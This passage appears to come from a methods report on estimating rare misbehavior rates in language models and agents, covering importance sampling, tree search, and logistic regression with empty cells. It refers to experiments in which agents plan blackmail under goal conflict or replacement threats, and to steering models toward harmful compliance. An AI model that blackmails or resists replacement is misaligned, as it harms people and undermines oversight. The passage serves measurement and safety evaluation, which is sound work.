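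The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, an assumption that fails if users adapt their prompts until one works. They also assume that ten scores from a small test set follow the shape of the extreme tail. The method gives a single number without a confidence interval. Jones and colleagues checked it only on collections up to about a thousand times larger than the test set.

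### Importance sampling

If researchers know which inputs are risky, they can test those more often than they occur naturally and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Suppose that one input in 500,000 contains a trigger, and that the model misbehaves in half of the runs with the trigger and in none of the others. The true rate is one in a million. A researcher puts the trigger in 50 of 100 runs and sees 25 misbehaviors. Each one gets a weight equal to the trigger's natural frequency divided by its frequency in the experiment:

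$$\text{weight} = \frac{1/500{,}000}{1/2} = 0.000004$$

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{25 \times 0.000004}{100} = 0.000001$$

A hundred runs have been enough to recover a rate of one in a million. Each event is weighted by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the natural probability of the case and $q(x)$ is its probability in the experiment. The estimate is unbiased (correct on average over repeated experiments) as long as $q(x)$ is above zero wherever misbehavior is possible.

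A method that is correct on average can still usually give an estimate that is far too low if the researcher has overlooked a trigger. Suppose a second trigger occurs naturally in one input in 100,000 and always causes misbehavior. The true rate is then 11 in a million. The second trigger appears in the experiment only by accident, in about one run in 200,000, so 1,999 experiments out of 2,000 don't include it and still give an estimate of about one in a million. In the remaining experiment, the event gets a weight of 2 and the estimated rate is 2%. A researcher who gets the usual result can't tell from it that the estimate is eleven times too low.

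Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made an early comparison of such methods. They used three very small language models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. Each method had to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token was a particular token. Wu and Hilton ran over four billion inputs to find the true rates, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and then allowed each method only 65,536 model calls.

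Wu and Hilton compared two forms of importance sampling with two forms of activation extrapolation. One form of importance sampling adjusted the probability of each input token separately, using gradients that show how much a token raises the target's score. The other took a random walk through complete inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that matter only together. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimates the rare event's probability from that distribution's tail. Importance sampling was more accurate. The token-by-token version did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

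Many of the raw estimates were zero, and the measure of accuracy is undefined for zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known rates of other tokens. A researcher working on a real problem would not have those rates. If the search finds no input that triggers the event, the estimate is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random would immediately give that hash's probability.

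### Sampling from an altered model

Wu and Hilton varied the input and had the model choose its output deterministically. Misbehavior experiments usually repeat the same prompt, so the randomness is in the output. Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied importance sampling to this case in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, collected responses from the unsafe version, and weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. A second model judged which responses were harmful, so they didn't have to match a particular wording.

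Their results show that a few harmless responses are weak evidence that a model won't comply with a harmful request. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, it complied at least once with 74%. Importance sampling gave estimates close to those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison excluded requests that had no harmful response among the 10,000, so it doesn't show how well the method works when ordinary counting finds nothing.

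Rewording a request could change the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was $5 \times 10^{-12}$, but for the worst of 25 paraphrases it was 0.15%. Ten thousand samples are far too few to confirm the lower figure, but the broader warning against relying on one wording seems sound. Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30% of the paraphrases to predict the highest risk among the rest, with good accuracy. This addresses a weakness in the work of Jones and colleagues, who mostly had to use the probability of a fixed sentence.

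Yang and colleagues trained the altered model instead of steering it, and checked their estimates against known rates as low as one in a billion. For single words with rates between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, their method used over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling, including training. For the rarest event that required three words in any order, it used only 11 times less. In the same study, a sampler from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found no events with rates below about $10^{-5}$.

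If the model is altered by training, it can learn one easy way to produce the event and neglect others that the original model would use more often. The importance weights of the observed events may then look reassuringly similar, because the neglected ways never appear in the sample.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Another family of methods keeps the original model and splits the rare event into steps common enough to measure. If one run in ten reaches a first warning level, and one in ten of those reaches a second, six such steps multiply to a rate of one in a million.

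In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a batch of responses at intervals while the model is writing them. They copy the partial responses that seem headed for the event, split each one's weight among its copies, and drop some of the others. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses that show the event. It is unbiased even if they guess poorly which responses are promising, but poor guesses make it much less useful. In a test with toxic stories, which occurred at a rate of about 1.2 in 100,000, the estimate was zero in 91% of repetitions with random grouping and in 3% with the best grouping. Counting with the same budget of 14,336 responses would give zero about 84% of the time. Even with the best grouping, the estimates varied by more than the rate itself.

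Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search through prompts in stages. Their method needs access only to the model's responses, so they could apply it to commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimated rates refer to an artificial distribution of prompts and do not predict how often the behavior occurs in normal use. The method also requires a graded measure of severity, which in the tests on commercial models was the length of the response. Most safety violations have no natural grading, so *SCARCE* (2026) tries to learn a measure of closeness to a violation from data.

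### Searching the tree of outputs

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree, in which each branch adds a token and has a known probability. If a researcher finds two separate harmful branches with probabilities of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $2 \times 10^{-7}$, the rate of harmful output is at least $5 \times 10^{-7}$. This bound involves no sampling error, unlike a confidence limit.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. Its program repeatedly extends the most promising partial response, judged by its probability and by how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful text. When a partial response counts as harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops extending it. The total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. Poor choices about which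 responses to extend make the bound weaker, but it remains valid as long as a harmful partial response stays harmful however it continues.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for the ingredients of an explosive, and any response naming one of three chemicals counted as harmful. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search found a lower bound of about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ on the rate of harmful responses. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful response, and its Clopper-Pearson interval ran from 0% to 5.2%. The search proved that the rate was not zero but did not lower the upper limit. Adding up the probabilities of harmless responses could in principle also give an upper bound, but to show a rate below one in a million, the search would have to cover more than 99.9999% of the total probability.

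### Long agent runs

Jones, Angell, Yang, Liu, Nazeri and their colleagues all tested single responses, which in Yang and colleagues' work were at most 50 tokens long. An agent may write many thousands of tokens between tool calls, and it can misbehave in many different ways.

Importance sampling with an altered model has a serious problem with long runs, because the weight of a run is a product over all its tokens. Suppose the altered model favors one misbehaving run over another by just 1% per token. After 50 tokens, their weights differ by a factor of 1.6, but after 10,000 tokens they differ by a factor of about $10^{43}$, and a single run determines the whole estimate. Angell and colleagues can limit this problem by using the unsafe model only for the opening tokens and then switching to the original. That suits chatbots, whose first few words often determine whether they refuse or comply,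 but an agent may start to cheat much later. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations but have not tested them.

Tree search is even less suited to long runs. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a particular sequence of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-46}$, so finding a few misbehaving runs establishes almost nothing about the rate. The assumption that harm is permanent also fails under some scoring rules. In the experiments described earlier, an agent that plans blackmail and then decides against it scores 0. The assumption would hold for an email the agent has already sent.

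Working in stages avoids the product of weights, but the researcher must be able to copy the agent's files and tools along with its text at every split, and to tell which unfinished runs are closer to misbehavior. Errors by the judge affect every method. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000, even a perfect estimate of the rate of flagged runs will be at least about one in 10,000.

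Extrapolation from the riskiest prompts may be the easiest method to adapt, since it can use any yes-or-no score and does not need token probabilities. A researcher could write 100 variations of a scenario, run each one 100 times, and fit the line to the ten variations with the highest rates. This would take 10,000 runs and forecast the highest rate among a much larger set of variations, not the rate in the original scenario. It would also need at least ten variations in which the agent misbehaved. If every count is zero, the researcher cannot extrapolate and has only the upper bound of about $3/n$.

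## Why logistic regression returns infinite estimates

To find out which factors make a model misbehave, researchers usually fit a logistic regression with a coefficient for each factor. If an experimental condition has no events, the best-fitting estimate of a coefficient can be infinite, but most programs print a finite number anyway. That number depends mainly on when the program stopped calculating, and its p-value can be close to 1 even if the effect is strong.

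### A likelihood without a peak

Take two cells from the two-by-two example, the baseline with 0 misbehaviors in 50 runs and the goal-conflict cell with 5 in 50. Let $x$ be 1 for runs with goal conflict and 0 for the others. The regression is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta x.$$

The intercept $\alpha$ is the log-odds of misbehavior in the baseline, and the coefficient $\beta$ is the log odds ratio for goal conflict. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the rates in the two cells, the likelihood of the data is proportional to

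$$(1-p_0)^{50} \times p_1^{5}(1-p_1)^{45}.$$

The part with $p_1$ depends only on the sum $\alpha + \beta$ and is largest when the sum is −2.20, which corresponds to a rate of 10%. The part with $p_0$ depends only on $\alpha$ and keeps growing as $\alpha$ falls. So lowering $\alpha$ and raising $\beta$ by the same amount always improves the fit, because the baseline rate falls while the other rate stays at 10%.

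| $\beta$ | Baseline rate | Probability of 0/50 in the baseline | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% | −21.522 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 47.4% | −17.000 |
| 4 | 0.20% | 90.3% | −16.356 |
| 6 | 0.028% | 98.6% | −16.268 |
| 8 | 0.0037% | 99.8% | −16.256 |
| 10 | 0.0005% | 99.97% | −16.254 |

The log-likelihood approaches an upper limit of −16.2541, but no finite $\beta$ reaches it. Statisticians call this a monotone likelihood, and "the estimate is infinite" is shorthand for it.

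As $\beta$ grows, the fitted rates approach the observed rates of 0% and 10%. Geyer (2023) stresses in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes* that, in general, the fitted probabilities converge even when the coefficients go to infinity. The estimate is infinite here because a rate of 0% has no finite log-odds.

### Separation and overlap

In 1984 Albert and Anderson worked out exactly which data sets give infinite estimates. Let $x_i$ be the list of predictors for run $i$, starting with a 1 for the intercept, and let $\gamma$ be a list of weights, at least one of them nonzero. Multiplying each predictor by its weight and adding the results gives the run a score, $\gamma^\top x_i$. Whether the estimates are finite depends on whether some choice of weights gives scores that separate the events from the non-events.

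- **Complete separation:** some $\gamma$ gives every event a score above zero and every non-event a score below zero.
- **Quasi-complete separation:** no $\gamma$ does that, but some $\gamma$ gives every event a score of zero or more and every non-event a score of zero or less, without giving every run a score of exactly zero.
- **Overlap:** no $\gamma$ does either.

At least one maximum likelihood estimate is infinite under both kinds of separation, and all of them are finite under overlap. (This assumes that no predictor duplicates a combination of the others.)

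The table gives an example of each pattern with a single numerical predictor. The separated examples come from Geyer's notes, which take them from a textbook by Alan Agresti.

| Pattern | Events at | Non-events at |
|---|---|---|
| Complete separation | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| Quasi-complete separation | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| Overlap | 40, 70, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 30, 60 |

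With an intercept of −50 and a predictor weight of 1, the score is the predictor minus 50. In the top row, the score is positive for every event and negative for every non-event. In the middle row, one event and one non-event score exactly zero, and the rest fall on the correct side. In the bottom row, the event at 40 lies below the non-event at 60, so every cutoff puts at least one of them on the wrong side.

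A two-group comparison with one empty cell shows quasi-complete separation. If the intercept has a weight of −1 and goal conflict has a weight of 1, each of the 50 baseline runs scores −1, which is correct because none of them is an event. Each goal-conflict run scores 0, whether or not the model misbehaved. The likelihood keeps rising as the estimates move in the direction of these weights, with the intercept falling and the goal-conflict coefficient growing at the same rate. Complete separation would require events in 0 of 50 runs in one group and 50 of 50 in the other.

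Which estimates become infinite depends partly on how the researcher codes the factor. If the empty cell is the baseline, both the intercept and the coefficient are infinite. If $x$ is 1 for runs *without* goal conflict, the intercept is −2.20 and only the coefficient is infinite. *Hypothesis Tests under Separation* (Rainey, 2023) recommends the coding that keeps the intercept finite because the results are easier to read. In a crossed design, an empty baseline can make several coefficients infinite, including the interaction.

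### What programs print

A fitting program starts from a guess and improves it in steps until the log-likelihood almost stops changing. In the example above, the log-likelihood is nearly flat by the time $\beta$ reaches 10, so the program will eventually stop and report its current estimate. Once the baseline rate is tiny, each step of the standard algorithm lowers the intercept by almost exactly 1, so the size of the reported coefficient mostly reflects how many steps the program took.

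In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2020) used 262 games from the start of the 2014–15 NBA season to estimate each basketball team's strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. The statistics program R reported their strength as −19.24 with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning that the true estimate is minus infinity. Anyone who trusted this output would conclude that there was no evidence of a difference between the 76ers and the Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games.

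*Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) shows the same problem in a survey of 659 people about visits to Lake Somerville in Texas. Everyone who had paid the lake's annual user fee had visited the lake. After 15 steps, R returned a coefficient of 15.98 for paying the fee, with a standard error of 602.91 and a p-value of 0.98, and again gave no warning. The coefficient implies that paying the fee multiplies the odds of a visit by almost nine million, but an analyst who looked only at the p-value might well drop the fee from the model.

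Different programs also give different answers for the same data. A UCLA tutorial uses four programs to analyze ten observations in which one predictor, X1, quasi-completely separates the outcomes and another, X2, does not.

| Program | Coefficient of X1 | Standard error | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 6.97 | 21.5 | Quasi-complete separation detected |
| SPSS | 17.92 | 5,140 | No final solution found |
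| R | 19.18 | 5,837 | Fitted probabilities of 0 or 1 |
| Stata | omitted | none | X1 predicts the outcome perfectly except at one value |

Stata gives the clearest explanation, but by default it drops the separating variable and every observation that the variable predicts perfectly. In this case, that leaves three of the ten observations. For the two cells above, Stata would drop the goal-conflict variable and all 50 baseline runs, which would remove the comparison the experiment was designed to make.

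### Why the p-value approaches 1

The p-values in these examples come from the Wald test, which divides the estimate by its standard error and treats the result, $z$, as a draw from a standard normal distribution. A value beyond ±1.96 counts as significant at the 5% level. The program calculates the standard error from the curvature of the log-likelihood at the point where it stopped. If that point is a sharp peak, nearby values fit much worse and the standard error is small. Under separation, the program stops where the log-likelihood is nearly flat, so the standard error is very large.

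For the two cells of the example, the squared standard error of $\beta$ is

$$\frac{1}{50\,p_0(1-p_0)} + \frac{1}{50\,p_1(1-p_1)}.$$

The second term stays at 0.22. The first term grows roughly in proportion to $e^{\beta}$ because $p_0$ shrinks toward zero. The standard error therefore grows exponentially and soon exceeds the coefficient.

| Program stops at $\beta$ = | Standard error | $z$ | Wald p-value |
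|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.58 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.26 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 8.54 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 63 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 9,345 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Along this path $z$ never exceeds 1.60, so the test can't reach significance no matter where the program stops. More precise settings make the program run longer, which moves the p-value closer to 1.

More data of the same kind don't help either. In a deliberately absurd example from Rainey, a treatment perfectly predicts 500 successes and 500 failures. If the treatment had no effect and success were as likely as failure, the probability of a result this extreme would be about 2 in $10^{301}$, yet the Wald p-value from R is 0.998.

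The Wald test practically never rejects the null hypothesis when the data are separated, so its power (the probability of detecting a real effect) cannot exceed the probability that the data are not separated. If the baseline rate is 1%, then, as shown earlier, 61% of 50-run experiments will have an empty baseline, and the Wald test will detect an effect of goal conflict at most 39% of the time, however large the effect is. Lowering the baseline rate further makes the true odds ratio larger and the test weaker. Rainey simulated 150 kinds of data set and found this pattern in most of them. Power rose until the size of the coefficient reached about 2 or 3, then fell.

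### Estimates for the other factors

When the estimate for one factor is infinite, the results for the other factors are usually still valid. In UCLA's example, SAS, SPSS, Stata and R all give the same coefficient for X2, the non-separating variable: −0.121, with a standard error of 0.61. In Rainey's simulations, the Wald and likelihood-ratio p-values for the non-separating variables differed by less than 0.01 on average.

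Geyer analyzes a clinical trial that resembles an AI experiment with several scenarios. Five medical centers compared a drug with a placebo, and two centers had no successes in either group. A regression with a separate baseline for each center gives standard errors above 20,000 for the center coefficients, but the treatment coefficient is still usable. Its estimate is −1.55 for placebo relative to the drug, with a standard error of 0.70 and a p-value of 0.028.

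The two centers without successes contributed nothing to that estimate, because a baseline of minus infinity fits their results whatever the treatment does. The same would be true of the 74 model-scenario pairings in Järviniemi and colleagues' data that had no misbehavior, if a regression gave each pairing its own baseline. Those runs would still be evidence that the rates are low, but the estimated effect of a threat or a goal conflict would come entirely from pairings where the model sometimes misbehaved.

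### Tests that still work

The Wald test is only one of three standard tests for a regression coefficient, and the other two don't need the curvature at infinity.

The likelihood-ratio test compares how well the data fit with and without the coefficient. Without it, both cells must have the same rate. The best common rate is 5 out of 100, or 5%, and the log-likelihood is −19.852. With it, the log-likelihood rises toward −16.254. That ceiling is finite even though the coefficient is not, so the test statistic is

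$$2 \times (19.852 - 16.254) = 7.2.$$

Comparing this statistic with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of 0.007. It hardly matters where the program stops, because the statistic is already correct to three decimal places at $\beta = 10$.

The score test looks only at the model without the coefficient and asks how strongly the data pull away from it. If goal conflict had no effect, half of the five misbehaviors would be expected in the goal-conflict cell. The actual count exceeds this by 2.5, and its standard error under the null hypothesis is

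$$\sqrt{\frac{50 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{2}} = 1.09.$$

The ratio is 2.29, its square is 5.3, and the p-value is 0.02. For two groups, this test is the same as the chi-squared test for a two-by-two table.

Rainey recommends the likelihood-ratio and score tests under separation, using a study of American governors as an example. No Democratic governor opposed expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance program, so party separates the data. The Wald test gives a p-value of 0.995 for party, compared with 0.003 from the likelihood-ratio test and 0.009 from the score test. For a regression table, Rainey suggests printing the estimate as ∞ or −∞, omitting its standard error and giving the likelihood-ratio p-value with a note explaining why. He also recommends including a penalized or Bayesian estimate, since a p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect.

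Sources disagree somewhat about whether the likelihood-ratio test is valid here. Rusch and colleagues write that its standard theory no longer applies under separation, and they cite an earlier paper by Geyer. But Geyer's lecture notes are more specific. The usual theory holds if the estimates of the *null* model are finite, even when the larger model has infinite estimates, because a test calculates how the data would vary if the null hypothesis were true. In the example, the null model has a rate of 5% in both cells, so its estimates are finite and the test meets this condition.

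The condition fails if the null model also contains a separated factor, such as a baseline for each of the two empty medical centers. Geyer solves this by removing the observations that the null model predicts perfectly, fitting both models to the rest, and counting only the parameters that can still be estimated.

Even when the null model's estimates are finite, the chi-squared distribution is a large-sample approximation and can be inaccurate with only five events. Listing every possible pair of counts shows how inaccurate it is. With 50 runs per cell and a true rate of 4% in both, the likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 9% of the time, compared with about 4% for the score test. The likelihood-ratio test is too lenient because it treats 0 against 3 events as significant ($p = 0.04$). If the factor has no effect and three events occur in total, they all land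 in the same cell about one time in four.

Rainey's simulations are consistent with this. The false-positive rate of the likelihood-ratio test ranged from about 2.5% to 10%, while that of the score test stayed near 5%. He still prefers the likelihood-ratio test by default because it was slightly more powerful. With cells of 50 runs and a few events, the score test seems the better choice, at least for a claim that a factor increases misbehavior. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use the approximation, gives a p-value of 0.056 for the same two cells.

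### Intervals with one finite end

Either test gives a confidence interval, which contains every value of $\beta$ that the test does not reject. The likelihood-ratio test gives the profile interval. For each candidate $\beta$, the analyst finds the best-fitting intercept and keeps the candidate if the log-likelihood is within 1.92 of its ceiling. For 0 out of 50 against 5 out of 50, the profile interval runs from 0.83 to infinity, which corresponds to an odds ratio of at least 2.3. The score interval runs from 0.33 to infinity, or an odds ratio of at least 1.4.

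The upper limit is rightly missing, because we cannot tell from the data whether the baseline rate is one in a thousand or one in a million, and the odds ratio would be about a thousand times larger in the second case. The lower limit is more useful because it shows how weak the effect could be.

Software can get even the finite limit of a one-sided interval wrong. In the lake survey, R's profile interval for the user fee correctly had no upper limit, but its lower limit was −25.6. That can't be right, because a coefficient that low would make a visit almost impossible for people who had paid, and all of them had visited. Geyer also warns that R's function for these intervals mishandles one-sided cases, and had to write separate code.

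Geyer's broader objection is that profile intervals have the same weakness as the likelihood-ratio interval for a single empty cell, whose upper limit was too low. He proposes generalizing the exact one-sided bound by keeping only the parameter values under which the observed extreme pattern has at least a certain probability.

When some runs are not perfectly predicted, as in the goal-conflict cell, Geyer combines this bound with an ordinary likelihood interval for those runs and raises the confidence level of each to about 97.5%. In the example, the baseline rate could then be as high as 7.1% and the goal-conflict rate as low as 3.1%. The lower limit for $\beta$ is about −0.86, so the interval now includes zero. This interval is quite conservative because it allows both rates to be at their least favorable limits at once. But together with Fisher's test, it suggests that the p-value of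 0.007 overstates the evidence.

### Checking for separation

With one or two factors, a table of counts is enough to find an empty cell. In larger regressions, separation can come from a combination of predictors that is hard to see in any table, and the printed output doesn't reliably reveal it. Rusch and colleagues describe a survey about sharing health data in which four respondents caused the separation. All four reported the highest knowledge and low trust in their insurer, and were completely unwilling to share. One of the affected coefficients was 0.86, which would not have looked suspicious.

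Software warnings are not dependable either. SAS and SPSS check for fitted probabilities close to 0 or 1 after a certain number of steps, and R's standard function makes a similar check. Geyer fitted a large set of models to data on alligator diets and found that nine had infinite estimates, but R had issued only two warnings. Rusch and colleagues show a false alarm, in which R warned of fitted probabilities of 0 or 1 for a regression on 120 people although the data overlapped.

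A reliable check doesn't fit the regression at all. It looks directly for weights that separate the data, which is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve quickly and exactly. Let $s_i$ equal $x_i$ if run $i$ is an event and $-x_i$ if it is not, so that a correctly sorted run always has $s_i^\top\gamma \ge 0$. The program then solves

$$\text{maximize } \sum_i s_i^\top \gamma \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_i^\top\gamma \ge 0 \text{ for every run}, \quad -1 \le \gamma_j \le 1 \text{ for every weight}.$$

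In the linear program that tests for separation, setting every weight to zero always satisfies the constraints. If no other permitted weights improve the objective, the data overlap. Otherwise the data are separated, and the nonzero weights in the solution show which coefficients have infinite estimates and whether each is positive or negative.

In the two-cell example, the baseline runs require the intercept's weight to be zero or negative. The goal-conflict cell contains both events and non-events, so the two weights must add up to zero. The solution is −1 for the intercept and 1 for goal conflict, so the estimated intercept is minus infinity and the estimated goal-conflict coefficient is plus infinity. If the model had misbehaved in a single baseline run, that run would require the intercept's weight to be zero or positive. Both weights would then have to be zero, and the estimates would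 be finite.

Two free R packages carry out this check. The detectseparation package, which builds on a 2007 Oxford thesis by Kjell Konis, reports whether each coefficient's estimate is finite, plus infinity or minus infinity. It mainly covers yes-or-no outcomes. The divoRce package, by Rusch and colleagues, also handles outcomes with more than two categories, such as a severity scale, and identifies the observations responsible for the separation.

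The packages also differ in their arithmetic. detectseparation uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which has rounding errors, so it has to treat very small weights as zero. When Rusch and colleagues set the tolerance for this far too low, it wrongly reported the lake survey's two cost coefficients as infinite, along with the one that really was. Their own package can calculate with exact fractions, which removes the problem but can be slow. A full diagnosis of data on 6,544 Ohio voters took about 35 minutes, although a quick check for overlap in another regression on the same data took less than a second.

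The Ohio data show why the check is worthwhile. The household's party affiliation was unknown for 757 of the voters, and none of them had voted in the 2004 general election. R estimated a coefficient of −6.4 for this category, with a p-value of 0.84, and gave no warning. (The regression was a probit model, which is similar to logistic regression but has smaller coefficients.) An analyst could easily have discarded the category as irrelevant, although it perfectly predicted the behavior of almost 12% of the sample.

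## Interaction terms when a cell is empty

Researchers cross factors to find out whether one changes the effect of another, for example whether a replacement threat makes goal conflict more dangerous. The interaction term uses all four cells of a two-by-two design, so a zero in any of them can make it infinite. In the running example, the estimated interaction is minus infinity because the baseline cell is empty, and a single misbehavior in that cell would have made it positive.

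### One run changes the sign

Let $L$ stand for the log-odds of misbehavior in a cell. The interaction is then a sum and difference of four such terms:

$$(L_{\text{both}} - L_{\text{threat}}) - (L_{\text{goal}} - L_{\text{neither}}) = L_{\text{both}} - L_{\text{goal}} - L_{\text{threat}} + L_{\text{neither}}.$$

With the observed counts, this becomes

$$-0.41 + 2.20 + 2.44 + L_{\text{neither}} = 4.23 + L_{\text{neither}}.$$

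The table keeps the other three cells as they are and varies only the baseline count.

| Misbehaviors in 50 baseline runs | Baseline log-odds | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| 1 | −3.89 | +0.34 |
| 2 | −3.18 | +1.06 |
| 3 | −2.75 | +1.48 |
| 4 | −2.44 | +1.79 |

An interaction is positive if the two factors together multiply the odds by more than the product of their separate odds ratios, and negative if they multiply them by less. The sign changes at a baseline rate of 1.4% (log-odds of −4.23). Zero events in 50 runs are compatible with any rate up to about 5.8%, so the interaction could have either sign.

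If the true baseline rate is one in 70 and the other three cells come out as observed, about 49% of experiments will have an empty baseline cell and an estimate of minus infinity. The other 51% will have an estimate of +0.34 or more. No baseline count gives an estimate near zero. A single wrongly scored transcript is also enough to change the estimate from minus infinity to a positive number.

### The same data without the interaction

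An empty baseline causes no trouble if the regression leaves the interaction out. This additive model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_G\,G + \beta_T\,T,$$

where $G$ and $T$ are 1 if goal conflict and the threat are present and 0 otherwise. As explained earlier, an estimate is infinite only if some set of weights separates events from non-events. A cell that contains both must then have a score of exactly zero. Three of the four cells do, which gives three conditions on the weights for the intercept, goal conflict and the threat:

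$$\gamma_0 + \gamma_G = 0, \qquad \gamma_0 + \gamma_T = 0, \qquad \gamma_0 + \gamma_G + \gamma_T = 0.$$

Only zero weights satisfy all three, so the data overlap and every estimate is finite. The additive model can't fit a baseline rate of zero without fitting another cell poorly.

An interaction term adds a fourth weight, which counts only toward the combined cell's score. The weights −1, 1, 1 and −1 then give the baseline a score of −1 and every other cell a score of 0, so the data are now separated and all four estimates are infinite.

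| Coefficient | Additive model | With interaction | Printed if the intercept stops at −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −4.55 | −∞ | −20.0 |
| Goal conflict | 2.23 (standard error 0.58) | +∞ | 17.8 |
| Replacement threat | 1.96 (standard error 0.53) | +∞ | 17.6 |
| Interaction | none | −∞ | −15.8 |

The standard errors behind the last column are all about 3,100, and the Wald p-values are all above 0.99. A researcher who adds an interaction to a regression with two clearly significant effects will therefore see both lose significance. The coefficients also change meaning. In the additive model, the goal-conflict coefficient is the effect of goal conflict at either level of the threat. With an interaction in the model, it is the simple effect of goal conflict when the threat is absent, which can be estimated only by comparison with the empty cell.

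*The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) reports this pattern in the health-data survey described earlier, which recorded willingness to share data on a four-point scale. The regression had infinite estimates when it included an interaction between trust and knowledge, but finite estimates without it.

### Which coefficients become infinite

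The location of the empty cell determines how many coefficients it affects. Sharifi Far, Papathomas and King (2019) prove in *Parameter Redundancy and the Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates in Log-linear Models* that if a model of counts in a table has a parameter for every combination of categories and one count is zero, the data can't determine that cell's own parameter or any higher-order interaction built on it.

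Under the rule, an empty baseline cell makes every coefficient infinite in a logistic regression with all interactions included, because each coefficient is calculated from the baseline's log-odds. If the empty cell is the one with every factor switched on, only the highest-order interaction is infinite. With three two-level factors, an empty baseline therefore produces eight infinite coefficients, while an empty cell with all three factors on produces one.

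The table applies this to the two-by-two design, assuming each of the other cells contains both misbehavior and good conduct. "Open" means any value of the coefficient fits the data equally well.

| Empty cells | Intercept | Goal conflict | Threat | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | −∞ | +∞ | +∞ | −∞ |
| Goal conflict only | finite | −∞ | finite | +∞ |
| Both factors | finite | finite | finite | −∞ |
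| Neither factor, threat only | −∞ | +∞ | open | open |
| All except both factors | −∞ | open | open | open |

With a single empty cell, the additive model always has finite estimates. In the last two rows, it has infinite ones as well.

### Interactions that the data leave open

Suppose that the model never misbehaves without goal conflict, so the counts are 0 for neither factor, 5 for goal conflict, 0 for the threat and 20 for both. Goal conflict now seems necessary for misbehavior. The interaction is

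$$1.79 + L_{\text{neither}} - L_{\text{threat}},$$

and both unknown log-odds have an estimate of minus infinity. If the two rates are equal, the interaction is +1.79. If the rate is one in ten million with neither factor and one in 10,000 with the threat alone, it is about −5.1. If those two rates are swapped, it is about +8.7. All three possibilities make two empty cells almost certain, so 100 clean runs can't distinguish between them.

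In the last row of the table, the AI model misbehaves in 20 of 50 runs with both factors and in none otherwise. An additive model in log-odds can fit these counts arbitrarily closely, even though they look like a perfect example of an interaction. The fit requires only a very low baseline rate and two very large effects, either of which alone still leaves the rate near zero.

Fienberg and Rinaldo (2012), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models*, discuss a related case that Shelby Haberman published in 1974. In a misbehavior experiment, the equivalent would be a baseline with no misbehavior and a combined cell in which every run misbehaves. Both outcomes then occur at each level of each factor, so tables that show one factor at a time look normal. The additive model nevertheless has infinite estimates, and the data do not determine the interaction.

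A likelihood-ratio test does not reveal the problem in any of these cases. The additive model already fits the data perfectly, so the statistic is 0, and a program that compares it to a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom prints a p-value of 1. Fienberg and Rinaldo recommend the same kind of correction as Geyer, counting only what the data can still determine. That leaves zero degrees of freedom here, so there is no test to perform. According to Fienberg and Rinaldo, R's standard function reports the uncorrected degrees of freedom.

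The printed coefficient can also look ordinary. In the health survey, the four respondents behind the separation come from two cells in which nobody was willing to share, one for each of the two lowest levels of trust. The program printed 0.77 for the interaction between the highest knowledge and the second-lowest trust. This coefficient only cancels the −0.77 for the second-lowest trust, so that the two empty cells get the same fitted value. A different coefficient would fit the data just as well.

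*Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) shows that some sums and differences of infinite or open coefficients are still finite, and that researchers can often make ordinary inferences about them. In the example where goal conflict seems necessary, the threat coefficient and the interaction are both open, but their sum, the effect of the threat when goal conflict is present, is finite. Comparing the 20 misbehaviors with the threat to the 5 without it gives an estimate of 1.79 with a standard error of 0.55.

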